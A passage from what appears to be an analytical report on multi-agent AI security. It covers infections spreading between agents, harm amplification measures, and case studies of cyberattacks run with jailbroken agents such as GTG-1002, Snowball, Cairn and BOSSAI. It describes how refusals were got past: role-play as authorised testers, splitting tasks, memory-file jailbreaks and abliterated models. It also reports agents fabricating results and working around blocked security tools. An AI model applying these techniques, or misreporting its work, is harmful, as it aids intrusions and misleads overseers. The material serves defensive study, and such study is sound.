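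This kind of spread would be hard to filter, but it is also weak. The bias faded as it moved along the chain, whereas Gu and colleagues' image was as potent in the last agent as in the first. The associations also differ between models, so a number that influences one model may not affect another. The messages never mentioned the animal, but they did show the agents' enthusiasm for a particular number, so a monitor that looked for odd repeated topics might still detect the spread.

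### Why the simulations disagree

The studies differ mainly in whether the framework or the agent does the copying. In *Agent Smith*, the framework saved every image automatically, so the model only had to produce the harmful sentence. In *Mind Viruses*, an agent had to accept a text, write it into a file and bring it up with the next agent, and it could refuse or forget to do any of these. A real deployment is closer to *Agent Smith* if its agents share a memory that stores whatever arrives, and to *Mind Viruses* if they only exchange messages.

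An infection spreads more slowly when agents run different models, because some of the agents it reaches aren't susceptible. Suppose each infected agent would infect three others on average (R₀ = 3) if every agent were susceptible, but only 30% run a susceptible model. If agents meet at random, R₀ falls to 0.9 and the infection dies out. The protection is weaker if agents running the same model mostly talk to one another, as they do inside many coding products.

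Most agents also communicate with few other agents. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few companies deliberately connected their agents into networks. An agent that reads documents but sends nothing to other agents can be compromised but cannot spread the compromise to them. Jing, Hu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads.

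In the chain experiments, agents with coding tasks also spread the instruction less than idle ones, mostly because they focused on the work and forgot to pass it on. If an agent's context ends with its task, the agent stops carrying the instruction, unless it has written the instruction to a file that it will load again.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested several of these obstacles together by building a small social network for agents. Their method failed to produce a text that spread well there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the infectious ones. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware, an install script that overwrote the agent's standing instructions, after which software did the copying, as in *Agent Smith*.

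These results may understate the infections that could arise without anyone designing them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that these infections may have been easy to stop partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would catch on among agents. He also warns that if thousands of agents read the same web page or code repository, one malicious passage could affect all of them at once, without having to spread from agent to agent.

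That possibility also makes infection less useful to an attacker. On a network where any post can reach any agent, flooding the site with posts may be easier than designing one that spreads by itself. Infection is more useful when the attacker cannot reach the target directly, for example when a company's payment agent takes messages only from other internal agents.

Spread between agents also makes clean-up harder. If the conditions that allowed an outbreak remain, removing 99.9% of the infected agents leaves enough for the outbreak to regain its former size in about ten doublings. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore expect that operators would have to reset most infected agents at once, or make them immune, to keep the remaining ones from reinfecting the rest.

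### Searching for infections in real use

The best place to look for this kind of spread has been Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they used keywords and then Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find about 2,000 posts, from some 400 authors, that asked agents to spread something. They then looked for later posts that repeated the same links, names or wording.

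The clearest attempt was a request that agents post in a forum called m/askmoltys, save the request in memory and add it to everything they wrote afterwards. Seven accounts that posted on a synchronised schedule produced most of the posts that at first made the request seem to have spread. Some other agents did follow it, so it worked as a prompt injection. Their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did, and the researchers found no sign that any agent had picked up the request from one of these other agents.

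A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to really spreading among agents. Its posts contained requests to recruit other agents and to run an installation command that replaced an agent's standing instructions. Activity continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But fewer than ten posts containing the command came from other agents, and people who found it funny may have done some of the spreading.

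The researchers describe this as a rough analysis. The keyword search would miss an infection that contained no open request to share it, and it covered only public posts, not email or company chat systems. The OpenAI agents that used shared message boards in 2026 adopted one another's exploits, but Anderson considers it unclear how far misbehaviour spread between them, because agents that found a board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

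## How much more many agents can do than one

An attacker gains little from infected agents or obedient sub-agents unless they do harm that the first agent could not have done by itself. As a ratio, amplification is:

amplification = harm done by all the agents involved ÷ harm the first compromised agent would have done alone

A value of 1 means the extra agents added nothing. The second quantity, what the first agent would have done alone, is hard to know in a real attack because other agents were involved. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same task to one agent and to several, but a single number doesn't show what kind of harm has grown.

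### What extra agents can add

Speed is the most obvious gain, since ten agents can search ten servers in about the time one agent takes to search one. But if a tenth of a job consists of steps that must happen in order, no number of agents can make the job more than ten times as fast. Speed also matters only if somebody might notice and interrupt the attack, because otherwise a theft that takes one hour does the same damage as one that takes ten.

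Several agents can keep an attack going for longer, because one can continue after another fails or after someone shuts it down.

Adding sub-agents may not increase access. Ten sub-agents with the coffee assistant's credentials can open only the files that the assistant can already open. Access grows when the assistant gets help from an agent with different credentials, such as the library's purchasing agent.

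One agent can send the same email to thousands of people, so an attack doesn't always need many agents to reach many victims. More agents help when each victim needs individual attention, as in a fraud that takes weeks of conversation.

An attack can also be harder to trace if its agents run on separate accounts and machines and each company sees only part of it. But sub-agents from one framework usually share an account, which leaves most of the evidence with one provider.

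### The HARP ratio

In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) measured how far an attack's effects spread within one group of agents. They built a simulated finance assistant with seven specialist agents, including ones for risk assessment, fraud detection and customer service. A transfer had to pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks, and then a final gate, before the customer service agent could carry it out. All the agents ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

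The researchers ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once under attack. They then gave each agent *a* a score *H*(*a*) for how much its output differed between the two runs. The score averages two AI judgements and a rule-based comparison of numbers, wording, account names and decisions. From these scores they calculated:

- local harm = the sum of *H*(*a*) over the attacked agents
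- global harm = the sum of *H*(*a*) over all agents that took part
- harm amplification = global harm ÷ local harm

Global harm includes the attacked agents, so the ratio cannot be less than 1. The table gives averages over three scenarios for each type of attack, with no defence in place. The impact column is a separate score, from 0 to 1, for how badly the whole run went.

| Type of attack | Local harm | Global harm | Ratio | Impact |
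|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several colluding agents | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared information | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

Compromising one agent produced the lowest global harm and impact. It also produced the highest ratio, mainly because the harm at the attacked agent was so small. Delayed and persistent attacks had the largest impact and one of the lowest ratios.

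The attack's effect also depended on the compromised agent's position. When a compromised risk agent understated the risk of a transfer, the attack succeeded 88% of the time and had an impact of 0.31, because later agents treated the rating as evidence. When a financial analyst agent gave false stock prices, the attack succeeded 44% of the time and had an impact of 0.05.

The ratio measures changes in output, which are not always harmful. The rule-based part counts how many numbers changed, but not by how much, so changing a $100 transfer to $101 counts the same as changing it to $100,000. A successful defence can also count as harm. In the stock-price scenario, a defence that checked each agent's work cut the attack's success rate from 44% to 6%. Global harm stayed at 0.55, but local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36, so the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.5. Local harm presumably rose because a blocking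 message differs from the agent's normal output.

HARP's denominator is the change in the attacked agent's output inside the same seven-agent system, not the change in the output of an agent working alone. HARP therefore cannot show whether the attacker would have done better or worse with a single agent, or what would happen with seventy agents.

The measured gap between many agents and one depends heavily on what researchers count. *SAIGuard* (2026) reports a six-agent test in which no agent deviated by more than 3% but the combined system deviated by 51.78%, over 17 times as much. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary errors and found a similar ratio, 17.2, for agents that worked without communicating. A central coordinator reduced it to 4.4. But the 17.2 and 4.4 figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The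 multi-agent systems failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### A tree of sub-agents

Suppose a jailbroken agent starts ten sub-agents, and each of those starts ten more. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents. If each sub-agent obeys a harmful order with probability 0.8, about 8 of the first ten will obey. If those that refuse start no others, the 8 start 80 more, of which about 64 obey. Including the jailbroken agent, about 73 agents act on the order.

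If each parent has *n* sub-agents and each obeys with probability *p*, the expected number of compromised agents is 1 + *np* + (*np*)², counting the first agent and two levels below it. The total falls quickly as refusals become more common. With eight sub-agents per parent, it drops from 73 when all of them obey to 21 if *p* is 0.5, and to 3 if *p* is 0.125.

The figure of 73 is an average, and the spread around it depends on whether the sub-agents decide independently. If they do, the chance that all of the first ten refuse, leaving only the main agent to act, is about one in ten million. If they all obey or all refuse together, that chance is 20%, and there is an 80% chance that all 111 agents act. The average then rises to 89.

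The number of agents is also a poor estimate of harm. If all 111 search the same files, most of their work duplicates the first one's.

### Repeated attempts

Extra agents can also try the same difficult step many times. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With a 5% chance per try, 50 independent tries have about a 92% chance of at least one success. If the tries are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance stays at 5%.

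Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose half of all servers have a flaw that an agent exploits in 10% of its tries, and the other half have no flaw. One try against a random server succeeds 5% of the time. But the chance that at least one of 50 tries against that server succeeds is only about half, because no try works on a server without the flaw. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the general rule that when attempts share conditions, such as a prompt or the difficulty of the task, the chance of at least one success is at most what the independent formula gives.

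The gap can be large. The table compares that formula with two sets of results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) collects results for two coding agents.

| Test | Success in one try | Number of tries | Prediction if independent | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
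| USEagent, software tasks | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands, software tasks | 26.8% | 5 | 79.0% | 44.1% |

In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario, but it never succeeded in 17 of the 40.

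Repetition still helps when a target is difficult but possible. AISI found that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who would probably fail on a single attempt would probably succeed at least once in ten.

Starting each attempt with a fresh agent may also work better than having one agent try again, because the failed attempt stays in the agent's context. Yang cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the earlier failures in the context. But USEagent and OpenHands started afresh each time and also did much worse than predicted, so some tasks may have been too hard.

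Each attempt also gives someone another chance to notice the attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, 50 attempts have about a 40% chance of raising at least one.

### Why agents fail together

Agents that are copies of one model are likely to make correlated attempts. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop, several agents independently titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group could build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

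Fifty copies of an agent looking for a way into a server may therefore start with the same few ideas. Their combined chance of success would then be lower than the formula for independent attempts gives, and closer to 5%. An attacker could reduce the overlap by using different models or giving each agent a different approach. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and often different models.

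Conformity can also help an attacker, since a trick that works on one agent will probably work on its copies.

### The vulnerability search

The clearest demonstration of what a large group of agents can do is a search for software flaws that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Its researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use a shared forum to coordinate with the others and review their findings. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. For comparison, the researchers also ran independent agents, each assigned to a particular section of code. This was legitimate security work, so the experiment shows what a group can achieve but did not test whether a jailbroken agent could organise one.

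| Method, using Claude Mythos Preview | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Tokens per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | about 102,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

Anthropic considers the coordinating and independent agents comparable in tokens per vulnerability within the core directories. The coordinating agents seem to have been three times as efficient overall, but they could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in those directories. About half of the vulnerabilities the coordinating agents found were outside the core directories.

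The result is good evidence that scale helps, since the larger group used about four times as many tokens and kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. It is weaker evidence that coordination helps, because the groups differed in budget and freedom as well as in whether their agents could talk to each other. A fairer test would give 45 agents the same budget and freedom but no forum.

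Coordination may still have helped, since the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such groups will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. But only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so the larger group missed 9 of the 21 that the cheaper search found. The model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

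### Coordination compared with extra computing

Many studies that credit teamwork for better results give the team more computing than the single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of agents beat one answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single-agent system could also produce several answers and combine them. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five debating agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers 74.7%.

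*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that one agent matched or beat several when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. These studies mostly tested question answering, where every agent usually sees the same material. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication cannot add information in that case but can when agents hold different evidence. Agents that have broken into different machines might therefore gain more from communicating than copies that read the same web page.

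Tasks that require tools give more varied results. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with similar limits on total work. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial research, where they could investigate different sources in parallel. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps, while a team wasted effort by assigning separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory.

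Scanning a thousand servers is probably like the financial research, while getting past one server's defences step by step is probably more like the planning game. Extra agents should therefore help an attacker more with reaching many easy targets than with breaking into a hard one.

Unlike HARP, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with several on the same harmful tasks. GPT-4o completed 10% of the web browser tasks when working alone. An orchestrator with two specialist agents completed 38%, but an orchestrator with one general agent completed 5%. On desktop tasks, the single agent completed 4.5%, and the multi-agent designs completed between 2.3% and 9.1%.

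Much of the increase in the browser came from fewer refusals. The single agent refused 75% of the requests at the planning stage, and the system with two specialists refused 40%. If an attacker has already jailbroken the single agent, it will refuse less often, and the larger system may lose much of its advantage.

### Costs and failures

Running agents in parallel saves time but not money. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in the logic of business software, allowed up to 528 agent-hours and $7,920 for one complete set of tests, and running them in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing that total. In another experiment with larger budgets, the systems still failed on seven of ten tasks, and only three of their eight successes needed more than the original time and money.

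Each further gain in success against a hard target also takes more tokens than the last. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised success on cyberattack tests by about the same number of percentage points. If going from one million tokens to two million adds five points, the next five points take another two million, and the five after that take another four million. The trend showed no sign of levelling off, so an attacker with enough money can keep improving the odds.

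Coordinating agents takes additional resources. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents to a software project at first reduced the tokens each one used, but use per agent rose again beyond a certain team size. Total use grew throughout.

Shared limits can cancel the benefit of extra agents. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it by checking the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. A website that limits login attempts could restrict a group of attacking agents in the same way, and their many requests would also be easy to notice.

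Large groups also struggle to combine their work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and the drop was steep for older models. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. This obstacle is therefore getting smaller, although every group still produced a bad game.

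Agents may also report results they do not have. When Anthropic examined more than a million training transcripts from Claude Opus 5, it found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If one sub-agent wrongly reports that it has found a working password, others may waste time trying to use it. An attacker with 50 sub-agents must check 50 sets of claims or use more tokens on agents that check them, as in the vulnerability search.

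### Many sessions without an orchestrator

An attacker could avoid some of these problems by opening 50 separate sessions, by hand or with a short program. If the agents work independently, it makes little difference whether a person, a program or another agent started them. Spawning is therefore a particular concern only if agents started by another agent give an attacker something that 50 ordinary sessions do not.

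One advantage of an orchestrator is that it saves the attacker labour. It can write the briefs, read the reports and send other agents after a promising lead while the attacker is asleep. A simple program can start 50 sessions with prepared prompts, but it cannot easily rewrite those prompts when one agent finds a password.

Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training on simulated social media campaigns, which included account bans and rate limits. The model scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in the two scenarios, but Anthropic judged that it would still need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign.

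A fork can also save the attacker from repeating a jailbreak that took a long conversation to build. If the jailbreak is a short piece of text, pasting it into 50 sessions works just as well.

Sub-agents make the largest difference after a prompt injection, as do agents started outside the framework. The victim pays to run the sub-agents, which may have credentials and files that the attacker's own sessions could not reach.

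Spawning sub-agents may even be a disadvantage for a user who has jailbroken their own agent, because one ban can stop all the sub-agents but can't stop 50 sessions on 50 accounts.

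## Attacks run with jailbroken agents

Attackers have used groups of AI agents against companies and governments since at least September 2025. In the clearest public cases, people built or installed the multi-agent system themselves and then got the models inside it to cooperate. A jailbroken agent that attacked a European telecom company for more than two weeks in 2026 seems to have worked alone.

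Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies and security researchers. An AI company can read what an attacker typed and what its model did, but it sees less of what happened inside the victim's network. Researchers sometimes find the agents' logs on a server that an attacker left open to the internet. Those logs mix real results with the agents' own claims of success, and few victims have publicly confirmed a break-in.

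### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

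The hackers jailbroke Claude through role-play, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping to test defences. Claude, acting as orchestrator, split each attack into tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to other Claude agents. The hackers' framework hid the purpose of the work from these sub-agents, and each task looked to them like routine technical work. Ding and colleagues later found that splitting tasks in this way can sharply reduce refusals.

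The hackers' own software ran this system. A person entered a target, and the software ran Claude on several targets in parallel, moved each attack from one phase to the next, and combined results from different sessions. Claude did much of the detailed planning, but Anthropic does not say that Claude assembled a group of agents on its own initiative.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, number and pattern of requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also approved using stolen passwords to move deeper into a network and made the final decision about which data to take.

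The estimate covers tactical work, so it probably leaves out building the framework. The human share was also more important than its size suggests, because a person had to approve each attack before it moved from reconnaissance to exploitation.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. The hackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

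Anthropic says it confirmed the successful intrusions and notified the affected organisations. But it named no victims and published no technical traces of the attack, such as the internet addresses the hackers used. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the company for withholding this evidence. Without it, other companies could not check Anthropic's account or search their own networks for signs of the same group.

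### What set GTG-1002 apart

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, compared GTG-1002 with many other attackers. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

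GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between risk and the range of techniques was only 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart, since the group had built software that let an agent carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Using an agent was common, as 80% of the attackers in the study misused Claude Code.

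The conclusion is plausible but depends largely on one case. The risk score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies would score highly on threat profile and impact whatever software it used. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers could not test whether orchestration predicted risk across the other accounts.

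Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

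### Multi-agent attacks spread

By September 2026, Anthropic had found GTG-1002's way of working among every type of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers wrote their own frameworks, while others used free hacking software such as PentAGI, which provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

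| Attacker | How it used agents | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group | A lead agent split up the work and sent it to many sub-agents in parallel | About 50 targets, with data taken from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | A framework helped manage sub-agents for reconnaissance, code review and checking findings | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
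| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | A workflow passed work on each target to parallel agents | Keys stolen from an AI vendor, then attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | In one theft, agents did nearly all the work | Data from about 200 customers of one software company |

Such an operation can require little experience, as two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates in Hunan province. The group's system saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume an attack. Thirteen agents also collected documents and social media posts on a schedule, even when nobody was at the keyboard.

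Several attackers ran their agents on stolen API keys, at the victims' expense. GTG-50029 did so for a month, and GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys as soon as it had them.

People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. In a Russian espionage operation, for example, a person chose each target, and the attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

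Anthropic gives far less detail about how these attackers got Claude to comply than it did for GTG-1002. It is unclear whether they had to jailbreak each agent or could avoid refusals just by assigning narrow tasks. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common multi-agent attacks are.

### Operation Snowball: one agent for two weeks

In autumn 2026, the security company Malbear Labs found another attacker's working directory. It contained more than 70 session transcripts and the reports of a jailbroken agent that had spent over two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the investigation, which Malbear named Operation Snowball.

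The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a model from a Chinese company. Its operator had written a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters, which told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

The operator told the agent which range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits, asked about weaknesses the agent had listed, and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one method of attack, the agent tried another without waiting for instructions. It also wrote a replacement for a blocked tool. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *IA autônoma invadiu operadora de telecomunicações na Europa por 2 semanas* (2026), the antivirus software did not recognise the new code.

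The transcripts showed the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, and account data from a healthcare organisation. The agent also reported reaching the telecom's billing records and millions of patient records. Mascellino notes that Malbear does not say whether it checked these claims with any victim, or whether the agent broke into all 13 organisations. Claude invented findings during the GTG-1002 attacks, so an agent's own report is weak evidence of what it stole.

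Neither account mentions the Snowball agent starting others. The 70 transcripts could easily have come from successive sessions of the same agent over two weeks. If so, the agent's reach came from the victims' shared infrastructure, because a break-in at one telecom provider opened a way to the organisations that provider hosted.

A second case also involved a single jailbroken agent, but its operator was much more active. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) describes a low-skilled French speaker who gave a Hermes agent 1,801 orders in nine days, or about 200 a day. The agent attacked more than 50 targets, and the stolen data included an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The operator had to keep giving orders, but needed only one agent to reach dozens of organisations.

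A jailbreak can also outlast its original conversation without the agent creating any others. Trend Micro describes an attacker who got Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to save an instruction in its memory file to carry out requests without ethical refusals. The software loaded this file at the start of every session, so each new conversation started out jailbroken. The attacker then obtained administrator logins for 29 websites and broke into at least one company.

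### The Cairn attacks

A campaign that began in late September 2026 reached far more targets. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source program that has AI agents work on a problem until they reach a stated goal. Some Cairn users had left their control panels open to the internet, so Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch the attacks as they happened. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) identifies more than 20 panels as probably malicious.

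Each task in Cairn is a separate project with a starting point and a goal, such as gaining control of a particular shop's website. Each project has its own board, where the agents post facts they discover and then decide what to try next. A person can also post hints there. Agents attacking one shop can therefore build on each other's discoveries, but the board does not connect them to agents attacking a different shop.

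The busiest operation, run by Chinese speakers, had more than 1,100 projects across 14 panels. Fagerland believes that it largely automated the creation of these projects. A typical task listed shopping sites in four countries, with each site's traffic and confirmation that software had checked that it could take orders. The attackers thus had an automated supply of targets and Cairn provided the agents, so no single jailbroken agent had to organise the campaign.

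Reuters investigated the same operation and attributed it to one hacker, though Fagerland calls it a group. Claims Journal carried the story as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. They seemed to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. The hacker's instructions described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, so any jailbreak as elaborate as Snowball's must have been elsewhere in the software.

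Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. This includes tokens used in failed attempts, but not servers or the hacker's time. The average was about $4 per site attacked, so the hacker could afford to fail at eleven sites out of twelve.

A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. One hundred of them done one after another would have taken about 96 days, not counting failed attempts, but the campaign had been running for only about three weeks. Working on many sites in parallel therefore made the campaign much faster. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that extra agents help most when a job divides into independent parts.

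The agents could also be resourceful against a single target. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found an exposed control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland told Reuters that such solutions were not straightforward to find.

The break-ins have better outside confirmation than those in the GTG-1002 or Snowball cases. Reuters identified victims by reviewing the hacker's activity in Cairn, then contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the hack affected a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins.

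Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The count of more than 100 companies is good evidence of the attack's reach but weaker evidence of damage, since some of the sites may have contained little of value.

### BOSSAI: when models refuse

An attacker in Taiwan built a system of 12 agents, called BOSSAI, but refusals were a serious obstacle. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by researchers at the security company Acronis, describes attacks on hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Some agents built and maintained the system, while others searched for weaknesses and attacked. The researchers confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services, including thefts of medical and personal data.

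Commercial models helped the operator build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Several required proof that the work was legal and stopped when the operator provided none. Chinese open-source models also refused, and their replies included lectures on cybercrime law. GTG-1002 had got past Claude a year earlier by claiming to do authorised security work. Acronis does not know whether a forged contract for such work would have persuaded the models in this case.

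The operator turned instead to "abliterated" models, which are downloadable models whose weights someone has altered to remove their refusals. Unlike a jailbreak, this changes the model itself, so nobody has to persuade it in each conversation. But these models were less effective, and the operator's own computers limited how well they could run. The agents made frequent mistakes, sometimes invented results, and produced more data than one person could easily handle.

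The operator had also told the agents to work without asking for help. As a result, they passed over some potentially valuable targets that they judged to be outside their task, including a Honduran military base. More human direction might have made the attacks more damaging.

BOSSAI is good evidence that refusals by commercial models can make an attack less effective even when they do not prevent it. It is weaker evidence about what twelve agents can do with a capable model that cooperates. The comparison with Snowball suggests that a single compliant agent may be more useful to an attacker than several unreliable ones, although the two attackers had different targets and software.

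### Who started the agents

A few other investigations give some idea of how attackers start their agents. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, from the security company Hunt.io, describes a case in which the operator's software, a framework called SecFlow, clearly started the agents. SecFlow converted the operator's short objectives into specialised tasks, then launched Claude or Qwen agents with the tools, network routes and target information they needed. Shared storage gave later agents access to what earlier ones had found.

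Fidelis Security describes another intrusion, in which different agents stole credentials, used them to get administrator access, and attacked the victim's system for building software. During negotiations, the attacker told investigators from the security team Unit 42 about using frontier models and purpose-built attack frameworks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) also attributes its case to a multi-agent framework used by a financially motivated attacker. The operators of the agent that Symantec caught looking for hijacked models had also prepared its tools and instructions in advance.

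An attack on government systems in Asia in July 2026 is harder to classify. The Israeli security company Dream recovered 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, the files recorded sub-agents labelled A to Q working in 12 waves, with up to eight active at once. Security Arsenal (2026), citing the Financial Times, identifies the target as a Taiwanese government network and describes minimal human oversight over four days. But the labels don't show whether a model decided to start new sub-agents or the attackers' software started them at the beginning of each wave.

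GTG-10007 comes closest to a compromised agent creating others. Its lead agent directed a group of sub-agents in a real operation, dividing the work and sending it to them. But the operators routinely ran agents this way, so the lead agent was using an arrangement they had chosen. The operators also kept the target lists and standing instructions that carried the operation from one session to the next.

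No public case shows a model deciding, after a single jailbreak, to create an unplanned group of agents. Clear evidence would be a log showing that an attacker jailbroke one agent and gave it a goal without mentioning sub-agents, and that the agent then started sub-agents to pursue the goal. Claude Code already lets Claude choose when to delegate in ordinary work, so a jailbroken agent would need no new ability to do this.

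Such a case could have occurred without appearing in a published report, because investigators concentrate on what attackers stole and how they got in, and may not record which message or program started each agent. Attackers also have practical reasons to use a framework instead of letting the model direct other agents, since a framework can keep its state between sessions and assign targets predictably. The clearest example of agents organising themselves is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines, but nobody had jailbroken those agents.

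## Agents that coordinated without being jailbroken

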